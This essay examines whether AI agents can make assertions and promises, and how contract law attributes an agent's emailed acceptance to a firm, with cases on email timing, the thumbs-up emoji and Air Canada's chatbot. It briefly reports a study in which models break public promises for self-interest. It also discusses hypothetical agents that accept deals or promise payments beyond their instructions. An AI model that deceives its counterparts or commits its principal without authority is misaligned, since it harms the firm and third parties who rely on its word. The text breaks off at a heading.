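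Models also do well on tests of *theory of mind*, the ability to attribute mental states to others. In one study that Tiehen discusses, GPT-4 correctly answered 93% of questions about six layers of mental states ("I know that you believe that I want…"), compared with 82% for people. He suggests that models succeed by learning how words such as "belief" and "pain" occur together in text. A model can find the word "pain" in the text itself, whereas people have to infer someone's pain from behaviour.

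*Assertion and Belief* (2026) gives this suggestion some support. It tested 12 models on sentences like "It is raining, but I don't believe it", which sound wrong because a person who asserts the first half normally believes it. The models mostly recognised the problem, but seemed to recall a rule about such sentences instead of reasoning about the speaker. Larger commercial models might do better.

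Tiehen adds that a model with a real theory of mind would use it constantly, to plead, threaten and lie in pursuit of its goals. He knows of little convincing evidence that models do this, and accepts that regular deception would count strongly against his view. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* examines games in which an agent publicly announces an action and can then privately do something else. According to its subtitle, leading models "easily break public promises for self-interest". But the study counts any departure from the announced action as deception. An agent could depart from it without having meant to mislead anyone, so the result does not settle whether models reason about other minds.

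The fifth step is the easiest to reject. On some theories, an assertion *expresses* the speaker's belief, and a speaker may be able to express a belief without having a concept of belief. Tiehen accepts that his argument might not apply to such theories. Williams and Bayne also point out that Grice's requirements may be too strict for ordinary adults, who often talk without working out what the other person thinks.

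### Answering for what one says

Another version of the sceptical argument concerns accountability. In *AI assertion*, Butlin and Viebahn (2025) argue that anything that asserts must have outputs whose function is to describe the world, and that those it deals with must be able to sanction it. A model trained only to predict text fails the first condition, because its function is to produce likely words. Further training for accuracy may fix that, but Butlin and Viebahn think nobody can sanction those models either.

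Williams and Bayne explain that sanctions in this sense require that listeners keep track of a speaker's credibility, that the speaker is sensitive to this, and that losing credibility is bad for the speaker. Models may meet the second requirement, because human ratings shape their behaviour during training. Butlin and Viebahn compare them to a thermometer that has a button for reporting wrong readings and recalibrates itself after enough complaints. The thermometer responds to criticism, but losing credibility isn't bad for it. They think a machine would probably have to be conscious, or care about something, before losing credibility could be bad for it.

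Williams and Bayne reply that the capacity to assert can develop gradually. A toddler who answers "zoo!" when asked about her day has only a rough grasp of what she is doing, and losing credibility hardly harms her, but she is doing something close to asserting. They call this *proto-assertion* and think that chatbots do it too. This seems to describe the evidence reasonably well, but it is less useful to the supplier, who needs to know whether anyone owes it money on Friday. Promising also requires more of a speaker than describing does, and the agent may have no access to the firm's bank account and may not be running on Friday.

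In *The Testimony Gap*, Sparrow and Flenady (2025) base their scepticism on the philosopher Robert Brandom's view that people who assert something take responsibility for justifying it. In one of Brandom's examples, a parrot reliably squawks "That is red" at red things. A listener can infer from the squawk that something red is nearby, but the parrot has not committed itself to anything, such as the claim that the thing is not green. Sparrow and Flenady think machines are in the parrot's position, because nobody can make sense of a machine feeling remorse or suffering punishment. On their view, a machine's output can justify a belief only if a person vouches for it.

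Keshet (2026) argues in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* that responsibility requires an agent that can bear commitments, and that learned probabilities fully describe how language models work. The second claim doesn't by itself show that language models can't make commitments, since a complete physical description of a brain wouldn't show that its owner can't make them.

*Meta-Reflection, Normative Commitments, and Responsible AI* (Fleig-Goldstein, 2026) argues that machines can be accountable. On this view, an AI system is accountable if it has strong enough commitments to the relevant norms. The paper proposes testing for these commitments by checking whether the system can change how it thinks when its internal resources change, so that it keeps making the best use of them in pursuing a goal. Such a test could help a firm choose a reliable agent, but if the agent fails anyway, the supplier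 cannot recover the price of its steel from the agent, which owns nothing.

### Speaking on someone else's behalf

A sceptic can still explain the purchasing email by treating the agent as a *proxy* that delivers the firm's speech acts. Williams and Bayne trace this idea to the philosopher Philip Nickel, who in 2013 described a father sending his eight-year-old daughter to buy flour. She says the words, but he makes the request and is responsible for it.

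Williams and Bayne object that an ordinary chatbot conversation has no obvious equivalent of the father. That objection applies to a general-purpose chatbot, but the purchasing agent plainly works for the firm, which fills the father's role.

A more serious objection, which Williams and Bayne take from Butlin and Viebahn, concerns how much freedom the proxy has. A spokesperson who reads out a statement only passes it on, but one who decides what to say makes their own assertions about what the employer thinks, and so needs the abilities that sceptics say machines lack. The agent chose "Friday" itself, so it does not seem to be just passing on the firm's words.

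The firm could answer that it decided in advance to treat what its agent writes as its own word. A shop that installs a vending machine commits itself to giving a drink to anyone who pays, even though the machine has no intentions and the owner never hears of the sale. But this answer covers only what the firm meant to authorise, and an agent can write many more things than a vending machine can sell.

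### Löhr's responsibility gap

Löhr argues in *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* that the proxy view fails for more sophisticated systems. A *responsibility gap* arises when people would normally hold someone responsible but nobody is an appropriate target. The standard examples are accidents with self-driving cars, whose makers cannot fully predict or control what the cars do. Löhr thinks broken promises by chatbots create a separate kind of gap, because a promise is owed to a particular person, whereas anyone in society may demand an answer for a death on the road.

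His main example is an imaginary future version of Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant, that keeps learning in its owner's home. If the owner orders chocolate through Alexa and receives socks, Amazon owes the apology, and the proxy view works well. But suppose Alexa promises to buy a new product as soon as it goes on sale, and then doesn't. Amazon finds no defect in the software and cannot explain the failure, and it had told the customer from the start that the device would make mistakes while it learned. Löhr concludes that neither Amazon nor any person broke a promise.

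People must therefore either extend the idea of responsibility so that the chatbot itself is answerable to its user, or conclude that it never promised anything. Löhr prefers the first option. He argues that the second leaves people with no words for what the chatbot does, because "promise", "order" and "claim" all imply that someone is committed.

Neither half of the dilemma is as bad as Löhr suggests. A person can say that Alexa "produced a sentence that reads as a promise", which is clumsy but clear. Some philosophers suggest that people who talk to chatbots are playing make-believe, like children using a cardboard box as a fire engine. Williams and Bayne object that this view treats chatbots too much like calculators, but the view explains how people can use the word "promise" without believing that anyone is bound. Amazon may also bear more responsibility than Löhr allows, because it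 chose to sell a device that produces such sentences.

Holding the chatbot responsible too would change little for a user who wanted compensation. It might explain smaller demands, such as that Alexa admit the mistake and buy the product now.

The purchasing agent is more like the chocolate order, because it writes to outsiders on the firm's business and the supplier never agreed to put up with its mistakes while it learned. Companies are also responsible for employees whose exact words they cannot predict. But an employee can be held personally responsible for a careless promise too, while a machine apparently cannot, which is the gap Löhr describes.

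### Emails that a person may not have written

The supplier may not know whether a person or an agent wrote the email. Cousens argues in *Large Language Models in Large Language Games* that this uncertainty threatens ordinary promises too. If promising requires a human intention, and recipients can no longer assume that a person wrote an email, they have less reason to treat any emailed promise as binding. They could rely only on promises they know a person wrote, which would make email much less useful for business. Or they could accept that language models perform speech acts, which would mean giving up the traditional role of the speaker's intention.

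The philosopher David Lewis compared a conversation to a game with a running score, which records things such as what the participants have committed themselves to. Cousens favours a theory in which an utterance is a promise because of how it changes this score. The theory doesn't depend on the speaker's intention or the audience's recognition of it. After the purchasing email, the score includes the firm's commitment to pay a deposit by Friday, and the supplier doesn't need to find out who typed the sentence.

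The score theory resembles Singh's model of commitments, which also does not depend on the sender's mental state. It still needs a rule for whose messages count. A fraudster who forges an email from the firm should not be able to put the firm in debt, even if the supplier finds the forgery convincing. The theory therefore makes the agent's intentions less important but does not settle whether the agent had authority to speak for the firm.

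### Three versions of the purchasing email

In one version of the story, a manager reads the email and approves its wording. In a second, she tells the agent to buy 400 units for at most €21 each and to settle the terms, and she never sees the email. In a third, she asks the agent only to compare quotes, but it accepts one and promises a deposit. The table shows whether each version contains a promise to pay on Friday, according to four views.

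| View | She approved the wording | She approved the goal | Nobody foresaw the promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person must intend the particular promise | The firm promised | No promise | No promise |
| The agent is the firm's proxy | The firm promised | The firm promised, if payment dates were part of the job | No promise |
| The agent can promise in its own right | The firm promised | The agent promised, and perhaps the firm did too | Only the agent promised |
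| The conversational score decides | The firm promised | The firm promised | The firm promised, if its agent's emails normally count as its word |

If the manager approved the wording, even someone who doubts that an AI agent can make promises can accept this one, because the manager vouched for it and the agent only drafted it. The firm owes the deposit on Friday unless the supplier releases the firm from the promise.

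The proxy view is the most sensible one when she approved only the goal. She meant the agent's message to commit the firm to some payment date, and let the agent choose it. If the firm were bound only when she had thought of Friday, firms could avoid commitments by checking their agents' messages less carefully. The firm should pay on Friday or ask for a release, as if she had chosen the date herself.

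The theories disagree most about the version where nobody foresaw the promise, but the supplier may have a complaint under all of them. The firm gave software the means to send emails in its name, and the supplier could not see the manager's instructions. If the supplier reasonably ordered steel because of the email, the firm should at least tell the supplier about the mistake promptly and help with the loss. The firm would owe this because it was careless, even if it promised nothing.

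Whether there was a promise matters more if the supplier has lost nothing. If the firm promised, it still owes the deposit on Friday, at least on the theories of Scanlon, Raz and Owens, but otherwise it may owe only a quick correction. If the agent alone promised, the supplier would still have to turn to the firm, because the agent cannot pay.

Sparrow and Flenady warn against holding people responsible for claims they could not have stood behind. That is a good reason not to hold the manager personally liable for a promise she never authorised, but a much weaker reason to excuse the firm, which chose to use the agent and benefits from it. The firm could reduce the risk by adding a note that a person must confirm any payment date. The supplier would then have less reason to order steel before hearing from a person, but the firm would find it harder to make a promise by email when it wanted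 to.

Scepticism about whether an AI agent can assert anything does not help the firm with the sentence about its budget. Even if the agent asserted nothing when it wrote "We had budgeted €21", the supplier can learn the budget from that sentence, as it would learn the temperature from a thermometer, provided the agent usually reports such figures correctly.

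## When an electronic acceptance makes a contract

Philosophers disagree about whether the firm promised a deposit if nobody there had Friday in mind. Courts pay much less attention to what a sender had in mind. They consider how a reasonable recipient would understand the message, and they apply fixed rules about when an acceptance becomes binding.

### The objective test of agreement

A contract needs an offer, an acceptance, an intention to create legal relations and *consideration*, roughly meaning that each side gives something in return. Courts in Canada, England and the United States use an objective test to decide whether the parties agreed. Keene (2023) explains the test in *South West Terminal Ltd. v. Achter Land & Cattle Ltd*, a Canadian ruling about a sale of flax. The judge must decide whether a reasonable person in the other party's position, knowing the background, would conclude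 that the parties meant to be bound, whatever they privately thought.

In the well-known American case *Lucy v. Zehmer* (1954), a couple signed an agreement, written on the back of a restaurant bill, to sell their farm for $50,000. The husband later said he had been joking. Virginia's highest court enforced the sale because the buyer had reasonably taken him seriously, even though a joke is not a promise on Searle's account.

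The supplier in the purchasing example had quoted a price, and the firm replied "We accept". A reasonable supplier would conclude that it had a deal. The same test applies if the agent picks the wrong entry from a list and sends the acceptance to a second supplier that had also quoted €18 for 400 units. That supplier would reasonably conclude the same, so the firm may have bought valves from a company it never meant to deal with. This assumes that the email counts as the firm's act and that no rule about mistakes releases the firm from the contract.

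### Sending or arrival

In September 1817, a firm of wool dealers wrote to a manufacturer in Bromsgrove offering to sell some fleeces and asking for an answer by post. They misdirected the letter, so it arrived late. The manufacturer posted an acceptance the evening it arrived, but the dealers had expected an answer sooner and sold the wool to someone else the day before the acceptance reached them.

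In *Adams v Lindsell* (1818), the court held that the dealers had broken a contract. The judges reasoned that if the dealers were not bound until they received the acceptance, then the manufacturer should not be bound until it knew they had received it, and so on without end. The two generals face the same problem, since no number of messengers can make them sure of each other. The judges ended the regress by choosing a point at which both sides were bound. English lawyers came to treat the case as the source of the *dispatch rule*, under which an acceptance sent by post takes effect when it is posted.

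The American version of the rule, in section 63 of the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, is that an acceptance sent in a way the offer invites takes effect as soon as it leaves the sender's possession, even if it never arrives, unless the offer provides otherwise. This lets the accepting party start work at once. It also stops a buyer from posting an acceptance, watching prices for three days and then cancelling by telegram. The drawback is that the person who made the offer may be bound by a letter that got lost.

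For faster media, English courts use a *receipt rule*, under which an acceptance takes effect when it arrives. In *Entores v Miles Far East* (1955), a company in Amsterdam accepted an offer from London by telex, a network of connected teleprinters. The Court of Appeal held that the contract was made in London, where the acceptance arrived. Lord Justice Denning imagined two people shouting across a river, where an aircraft drowns out the answer and there is no contract until the speaker repeats it. People using an instant medium usually notice such a failure, so it is fair to expect them to try again.

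The House of Lords confirmed the rule in *Brinkibon v Stahag Stahl* (1983), but Lord Wilberforce warned that it could not cover every situation, such as when a message was sent outside office hours. In both cases the parties argued about *where* they had made the contract, because that affected whether English courts could hear the dispute.

German law has had a receipt rule since 1900. Under section 130 of the Civil Code, a declaration made to someone who is not present takes effect when it reaches them, unless a withdrawal reaches them earlier or at the same time. Under article 18 of the UN convention on international sales of goods (CISG), an acceptance also takes effect when it reaches the person who made the offer. Article 22 allows the sender to withdraw it if the withdrawal arrives before the acceptance or at the same time, and article 15 does the same for offers.

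According to the CISG Advisory Council (2024), a group of scholars who publish interpretations of the treaty, an email reaches the supplier once the supplier can retrieve it, for instance from its server, even if nobody reads it. The council takes this view partly because it is much easier to prove when a message became available than when someone paid attention to it. The law therefore binds the firm earlier than Reinach would have, because he thought that a promise creates no obligation until its addressee has taken it in.

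### Where email fits

An email resembles a letter because it may pass through other companies' machines and the sender often does not learn whether it arrived, but it usually takes seconds, like a telex. In *Chwee Kin Keong v Digilandmall.com* (2004), a Singapore judge set out the arguments for applying the letter rule and the telex rule to email, then decided the case on other grounds.

In *Thomas v BPE Solicitors* (2010), an English judge preferred to apply the rule for instant messages, rather than the one for letters, to emailed acceptances. But he did not find it easy to say whether such an acceptance takes effect when it arrives or only when the recipient could reasonably be expected to have read it. His comments do not bind later courts, because he found that the email in question was not an acceptance.

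In the United States, section 64 of the Restatement treats the telephone and other nearly instantaneous two-way media like a conversation in person. Email is fast, but its sender, unlike a caller, cannot tell whether the recipient is following. The dispatch rule in section 63 therefore seems to fit email better.

In 2022, Germany's highest civil court ruled on an attempt to cancel an email. A contractor's lawyer had emailed a customer at 9:19 on a Friday morning, claiming about €14,300 as the final amount due. At 9:56 the lawyer sent a second email, telling the customer to disregard the first because the contractor had not finished checking the figure. The contractor then sent a final bill for about €22,200. The customer paid the lower figure, and the contractor sued for the rest but lost. The court held that an email between businesses arrives when it is available on the recipient's server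 during normal business hours, whether or not anyone opens it. The first email was therefore an offer to settle that the contractor could no longer withdraw 37 minutes later, and the customer accepted that offer by paying.

The court did not decide what happens outside business hours. Many German lawyers would treat an email that lands at 10 p.m. as arriving the next morning. A cancelling email sent to the same inbox at 10:02 p.m. would then count as arriving at the same time, so it would be early enough. The CISG Advisory Council's definition has no exception for office hours.

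### When an email counts as sent and received

Section 15 of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA) and article 10 of the Electronic Communications Convention define the relevant times more precisely. UETA is a model law that every American state except New York has adopted, according to the law firm Proskauer. The convention is a treaty on international contracts published by the United Nations (2007).

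| | UETA, section 15 | Convention, article 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Sent | When the message, properly addressed and in a form the recipient's system can process, enters a system outside the control of the sender and anyone sending it on the sender's behalf | When it leaves a system controlled by the sender or by whoever sent it on the sender's behalf |
| Received at the address chosen for such messages | When it enters that system in a form the system can process, and the recipient is able to retrieve it | When the recipient becomes able to retrieve it |
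| Received at another of the recipient's addresses | Not covered; other law decides | When the recipient can retrieve it and knows that someone has sent it there |
| Does anyone have to read it? | No | No |

UETA has a separate test for internal email, which may never leave the sender's system. It counts as sent when it enters the part of the system the recipient controls. The Convention uses the time of receipt instead.

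Both definitions include systems that another company runs to send the firm's mail. If the firm uses Gmail, an email that Google is still holding during the "Undo" delay has left the firm's office but does not yet count as sent. The firm can stop it without having accepted anything.

The address matters too. The CISG Advisory Council gives the example of an acceptance sent to a mailbox for consumer complaints, which a sender should know is the wrong place for it. If the purchasing agent found that address on the supplier's website and used it, the acceptance would normally have no effect until someone at the supplier became aware of it. The sender also bears the risk of misspelling the address. If the supplier's spam filter catches a correctly addressed email, the supplier normally bears the risk because it controls the filter.

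Neither set of rules determines whether a contract begins when the acceptance is sent or when it is received. UETA is "NOT a general contracting statute", according to its introductory note, which Proskauer quotes. A court would use section 15 to determine when the acceptance was sent and when it was received, then apply ordinary contract law to decide which time matters.

UETA's official comments also leave open what happens if a sender recalls an email from the recipient's mailbox. Under the dispatch rule, the firm would probably still be bound, because its acceptance took effect before the recall. Under the Restatement's commentary, an acceptance sent by letter binds the sender even if the sender can reclaim the letter from the post office.

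### A cancelling email two minutes later

Suppose the purchasing agent's acceptance leaves the firm's system at 10:00:00 on a working day and reaches the supplier's server at 10:00:05. The firm notices the email and writes, "Please ignore our acceptance." This second email reaches the server at 10:02, and the sales manager reads both emails at 10:30.

| Rule | Acceptance takes effect | A withdrawal must arrive | Is 10:02 early enough? |
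|---|---|---|---|
| Dispatch rule | 10:00:00 | No withdrawal possible after sending | No |
| English receipt rule, if arrival is enough | 10:00:05 | Before 10:00:05 | No |
| English receipt rule, if the supplier must have had a reasonable time to read | Some time after 10:00:05 | Before that time | Possibly |
| German Civil Code, section 130 | 10:00:05 | By 10:00:05 | No |
| CISG | 10:00:05 | By 10:00:05 | No |

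Under UETA and the Convention, the message would be sent at 10:00:00 and received at 10:00:05. Other law would determine the other entries in the table.

The results may seem harsh, because the supplier can hold the firm to an order for 400 units even though nobody has reserved any stock. The sales manager may even read the cancellation first, since many mail programs put the newest message at the top. But if the contract depended on reading, the firm couldn't tell when it had one, and a supplier that regretted the deal could claim not to have opened the acceptance. The English variant in the third row avoids some of these problems by using the time when the supplier *should* have read the email, although people could still argue about whether two minutes was enough.

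An email cancelling an acceptance almost never arrives in time because it travels no faster than the acceptance. The CISG Advisory Council likewise says that a sender can rarely overtake an electronic offer. When businesses wrote letters, a telegram or telephone call could arrive days before the post. The five seconds in this example also give a buyer little time to watch the market before deciding whether to cancel. The risk that buyers would do this was one of the better reasons for the dispatch rule.

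A telephone call could still help if something delays the acceptance. If the supplier's server is down, the acceptance waits on the firm's own server, which may not try again for half an hour. While it waits there, it does not count as sent. If the firm deletes it from the queue or calls the supplier during that time to say that it does not accept, the firm will not be bound under any of the rules in the table.

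The rules give different results if the email has left the firm's system but is stuck on a machine that neither company controls, so it has not reached the supplier's. Under the CISG or German law, a call at 10:05 withdraws the acceptance. Under the dispatch rule, the firm is already bound and can only ask the supplier to release it. But if the supplier relies on the call and sells the units to someone else, under the Restatement's commentary the firm could not change its mind again and demand them.

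The supplier may also want to cancel. Cancelling an offer after it has taken effect is called *revocation*. Suppose the supplier has sold its last units elsewhere, and an email revoking the quote reaches the firm at 10:00:03, while the firm's acceptance is on its way:

- Under the dispatch rule, the revocation is too late, because the firm accepted at 10:00:00.
- Under the English receipt rule, the revocation arrives before the acceptance takes effect, so there is no contract.
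- Under article 16 of the CISG, the supplier cannot revoke its quote once the firm has dispatched an acceptance. For the next two seconds the firm could in theory still withdraw, but the supplier could not.
- Under German law, the quote normally binds the supplier for a reasonable time unless the supplier has excluded this, so the revocation fails.

### The thumbs-up case

The dispute in *South West Terminal v Achter* was about what a reply meant, not when it arrived. South West Terminal, a grain company in Saskatchewan, had bought grain from Chris Achter's farming company for years. On 26 March 2021 its buyer, Kent Mickleborough, sent farmers a text message offering $17 a bushel for flax to be delivered in the autumn. He then spoke to Achter by phone, drew up a contract for 87 tonnes, signed it and texted Achter a photograph of the front page with the words "Please confirm flax contract".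 Achter replied with a thumbs-up emoji.

Achter's flax crop failed, and he delivered nothing. The price had risen to $41 a bushel by the end of November. Achter said the emoji meant only that he had received the document. He had expected to see the full terms later, including an "act of God" clause to protect him if the crop failed.

Keene, who heard the case, looked at what the two men had done before. Three times in 2020, Mickleborough had texted a photograph of a wheat contract and asked Achter to confirm its terms. Achter had answered "Looks good", "Ok" and "Yup", then delivered the wheat and taken the money. Keene concluded that a reasonable bystander who knew this history would take the thumbs-up as another yes. Achter had wanted a different kind of contract, but that made no difference because he had never told Mickleborough.

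The damages were the difference between the market price and the contract price, which came to $944.83 a tonne:

> 87 × $944.83 = $82,200.21

Achter's best argument was that this deal differed from most of the earlier ones. He had usually sold grain he had already harvested, so he ran little risk of being unable to deliver, but in March he had not yet planted the flax. Keene gave more weight to the title on the front page, which showed that this was the usual kind of contract. The company's grain manager also testified that it had made 1,187 contracts of that kind in 15 months and only 10 of the kind Achter said he expected. These figures come from a later period, but they help explain why Mickleborough would not have guessed what Achter wanted.

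In *Achter Land & Cattle Ltd. v South West Terminal Ltd* (2024), Leurer, Barrington-Foote and a third judge agreed on appeal that the parties had made a contract. Leurer wrote that a thumbs-up can also be a mere acknowledgement, and that Keene would have been wrong to hold that it always means "I agree". An "X" can likewise be a signature, a sign of disagreement or a mark made to test a pen.

The judges split over a further requirement. Under Saskatchewan law, a party can enforce a contract for goods worth $50 or more only if the other side has signed a written note of it, accepted some of the goods or paid something towards them. Leurer and the third judge held that Achter had signed. Mondaq's *Court of Appeal Affirms Thumbs-Up Emoji Can Constitute an Electronic Signature* explains that the emoji showed his assent, while the data sent with it, including his telephone number, identified him.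 Barrington-Foote thought there was too little evidence that Achter had meant the emoji as a signature, even though he had agreed to the terms. His objection has some force, because if any text message that shows agreement is also a signature, the requirement adds very little to a deal made by text.

The Supreme Court of Canada declined to hear a further appeal in *Achter Land & Cattle Ltd. v. South West Terminal Ltd* (2025). The award therefore stands, but the court did not decide what the emoji would mean between people who had never done business with each other.

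*New Technology and Contract Formation* (Girgis, 2024) presents Keene's ruling as part of the common law's continuing evolution. Leurer describes the emoji as only a "modern twist" on the familiar fact that words and symbols can have several meanings. Leurer's description seems more accurate, since Keene would have reached the same result if Achter had texted "Yup".

An AI agent that has just taken over someone's correspondence may accept an offer unintentionally because it doesn't know the history of the business relationship. Suppose a firm's previous buyer always accepted quotes by replying "Thanks, got it". The agent, which has never seen those emails, sends the same words only to acknowledge receiving a new quote. The supplier remembers the earlier orders and could reasonably treat the reply as an acceptance.

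### What keeps an acceptance from binding

An acceptance makes a contract only if there was an offer to accept. Mickleborough's first text message was only an invitation to farmers to negotiate. Under Article 11 of the Electronic Communications Convention, a proposal open to anyone online, such as a price list on a website, is also an invitation unless the seller clearly means to be bound. If the supplier's quote had been only an invitation, the firm's "acceptance" would itself have been an offer, and the firm could have cancelled it before the supplier agreed.

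A reply that changes the terms may also fail as an acceptance. Under Article 19 of the CISG, a reply with different payment terms normally counts as a rejection and a new offer, even if the sender words it as an acceptance. If the supplier's quote required full payment on delivery, the firm could argue that its sentence about Friday's deposit changed the terms. A court might instead read that sentence as a separate promise to pay part of the price early.

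The parties must have settled the essential terms. Achter argued that they had not, because the delivery date was only "Nov" and he had not received the back of the contract. Keene rejected both points. The two men had discussed November 2021, Achter knew the standard terms from earlier contracts, and the front page named the parties, the goods and the price. In an earlier Saskatchewan case that Keene cited, Justice Jackson distinguished three ways in which an agreement can be too uncertain:

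- it lacks an essential term;
- the parties have only agreed to reach an agreement later;
- an important term is too vague for a court to apply.

Courts and legislatures differ over how much the parties can leave open. In *May and Butcher v The King* (1929), the House of Lords found no contract in a deal to buy surplus tents at prices that the parties would agree on from time to time. Under section 2-305 of the American Uniform Commercial Code, by contrast, the parties can make a contract without settling the price if they meant to be bound, and the buyer usually owes a reasonable price.

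A firm that wants to negotiate without committing itself can write "subject to contract". In English practice, this means neither side is bound until they make a formal contract, however complete the terms look. The firm could instruct its agent to include the phrase in every email about a purchase, but it could then no longer close a deal by email, and it could still become bound by its conduct. In *RTS Flexible Systems v Müller* (2010), two companies had a draft contract for packaging machinery that was to have no effect until they signed it. They never signed, but they carried on with the work and the payments. The UK Supreme Court held that they had waived the signature requirement and made a contract anyway.

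Some contracts require a particular form. A sale of land in Germany needs a notary, so no exchange of emails can complete one. English law requires a signed document for a sale of land, but an automatic email footer can count as a signature. In *Neocleous v Rees* (2019), a solicitor's email program automatically added his name and contact details to an email that settled a land dispute. The judge held that this footer was a signature because the solicitor had set up the program to add it and knew that it would appear.

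The CISG does not require a contract for the sale of goods to be written or signed unless a country has opted out of that rule. For an order of 400 valves between companies in two CISG countries, the email's first sentence would usually be enough to make a contract.

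## Who is bound by an AI agent's message

The email accepting 400 valves makes a contract only if the law treats it as the firm's act. This step, which lawyers call *attribution*, treats the output of an automated system as the act of a particular person or company. If a manager had typed the email, attribution would not be in dispute. But the purchasing agent is not a legal person. It can't own money, owe money or appear in court, so there is no buyer unless the email counts as someone else's act.

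To attribute the email to the firm, a court would first have to establish that it came from the firm's system and was not forged. It would then have to decide whether the words amounted to an acceptance and whether the firm could escape the deal because of a mistake.

### Electronic agents in American law

American lawmakers dealt with part of this question before language models existed. UETA, the 1999 model law on electronic transactions, has rules for "electronic agents". The Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout* quotes the definition, which covers any program or other automated means that someone uses "independently to initiate an action or respond to electronic records" without an individual's review. Both software that reorders stock and the purchasing agent fit this definition.

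Section 14 contains three rules, which Massachusetts enacted in the Massachusetts General Court's *Automated transactions; contracts*:

- Two electronic agents can form a contract with each other, even if no individual knew what they did or reviewed the terms.
- An electronic agent and an individual can form a contract, for instance when the individual freely does something that he or she has reason to know will make the electronic agent complete the deal.
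- Ordinary contract law determines the terms.

The first rule would apply if order software at the supplier handled the firm's email, and the second would apply if the sales manager handled it. Either way, the firm can't defeat the contract just by showing that nobody at the firm read the email before it went out.

Section 14 does not specify who is bound by the contract. Section 9 attributes an electronic record to a person if it was that person's act, and lets the other side prove this in any way, such as by showing that a security procedure worked. Under the official comment to section 9, a person's acts include those of their electronic agent. The supplier would therefore try to show that the email came from the firm's account and that the firm had deployed the agent there.

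The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 has a similar rule, which matters most in New York, the one state without UETA. A court may not refuse to enforce a contract solely because an electronic agent helped to make it, as long as the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". The act doesn't define when an action is attributable, so a court has to decide that under other law.

UETA's drafters assumed that programs would work within preset instructions, but their official comments acknowledged that artificial intelligence might let programs act autonomously. They left courts to interpret the definition of "electronic agent" accordingly. The Future of Privacy Forum concludes that today's shopping agents can probably bind the people who use them. That caution seems right, because the drafters predicted the technology but didn't work out how its actions should be attributed.

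### Article 7 of the UNCITRAL Model Law

In July 2024 UNCITRAL, the United Nations body for international trade law, adopted its Model Law on Automated Contracting. It has no force until a country enacts it. UNCITRAL (2025) published the text with a guide for legislators. The Model Law covers any computer system that can act without a person's review, whether or not its output is predictable. Article 7 deals with attribution in four paragraphs:

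1. Between the parties to a contract, the procedure they have agreed on determines whose action it is.
2. If they have agreed on none, the action belongs to the person who uses the system for that purpose.
3. A person can't avoid attribution solely because the outcome was unexpected.
4. Other law governs the legal consequences.

The firm and the supplier might agree on a procedure in a long-term supply contract, or by joining a trading platform whose rules contain one. For example, they could agree that an order counts as the firm's only if it carries a code from the firm's purchasing system.

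Without an agreed procedure, the guide attributes the action to the person with the strongest link to it, which a court judges objectively from all the circumstances. It lists five factors that may be relevant:

- who deployed the system;
- who controlled its settings and the action;
- who gained from the action;
- the nature and purpose of the contract;
- trade customs and the parties' earlier practice.

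For the purchasing email, these factors point to the firm. It deployed the agent, could limit what the agent bought and would receive the valves. The company that trained the language model also influenced the email's wording, but it wasn't trying to buy anything. The guide distinguishes the company that operates a system from the person who uses it to trade. If the software was defective, the firm may have a claim against the software's provider, but that dispute would not involve the supplier.

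If the firm's manager asked the agent only to compare quotes, the firm could use the words "for that purpose" to argue that it used the system for research and never to accept anything. The argument would probably fail. Under the guide, the user need not know about the individual operations that follow from using the system, and a court need not find out what the user was thinking. Also, no one else has a stronger link to the email than the firm.

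Suppose instead that the agent was meant to order 400 valves and ordered 4,000. Article 7 still attributes the order to the firm, even if the firm did not expect it. The guide leaves the legal effect of the surprise to other rules of contract law, such as those on mistake, and the Model Law offers an optional rule in article 8. It makes sense to separate attribution from surprise because a language model's exact output is never fully predictable. If a firm could disown any message it had not expected, it could keep its agent's good bargains and reject the bad ones, and the supplier could not check what the firm had expected.

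Attribution does not settle who has to pay, either. If the order for 4,000 valves is attributed to the firm, the supplier knows whom to pursue, but a court might still find that the order was not a valid acceptance or that the firm has a defence. UNCITRAL calls attribution a preliminary step to applying the rules on liability.

The drafters considered a rule on how to establish what a company "intended" or "knew" when its system acted without human review. One suggestion was to look at how the company had designed the system and in what circumstances it had deployed it. They left the rule out because national laws differ so much in what they require about states of mind, and judges will have to decide case by case.

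### Air Canada's chatbot

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario in November 2022, and Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto. According to the site's chatbot, passengers who had already travelled could claim the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The answer linked to a page where the airline ruled out claims after travel. Moffatt bought a ticket in each direction and applied for the reduction within a week. Air Canada later admitted that the chatbot's answer contained "misleading words" but would not refund the difference.

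Moffatt took the dispute to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims. In the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the tribunal member Christopher Rivers treated the claim as one for *negligent misrepresentation*. A person who makes such a claim has to prove that:

- the other side owed them a duty of care;
- it made an untrue or misleading statement;
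- it was negligent in making the statement;
- they reasonably relied on the statement;
- they lost something as a result.

Rivers found all five. Air Canada had argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. He took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". He considered the chatbot part of the airline's website and saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of the site against another.

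Rivers awarded 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages, for a total of $812.02 with interest and fees. By the tribunal's own figures, the damages should have been $670.88. The award was $20 too low because Rivers gave the price of the two tickets as $1,630.36 instead of $1,640.36 and overstated the reduced price of the outward flight by $10.

Rivers did not decide that the chatbot had made a promise or a contract, although Nover wrote in *Keeping your promises* that the airline had to "honor the promises" of its chatbot. The confusion is understandable, because Rivers measured Moffatt's loss as the difference between the price paid and the bereavement fare, the same amount Moffatt would have received if the airline had kept a promise. A supplier could cite the reasoning if a firm's AI agent had falsely written "We have sent the deposit" and the supplier had lost money by believing it, but could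 not rely on the decision to show that an agent's acceptance binds the firm.

The decision is also a weak precedent. Within days, the legal scholar Steve Hedley (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, called it a low-level decision with a rather superficial analysis. Air Canada made the tribunal's work easier because it did not explain its argument about the chatbot and relied on contract terms without producing them.

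### A chatbot's offer of 100,000 yuan

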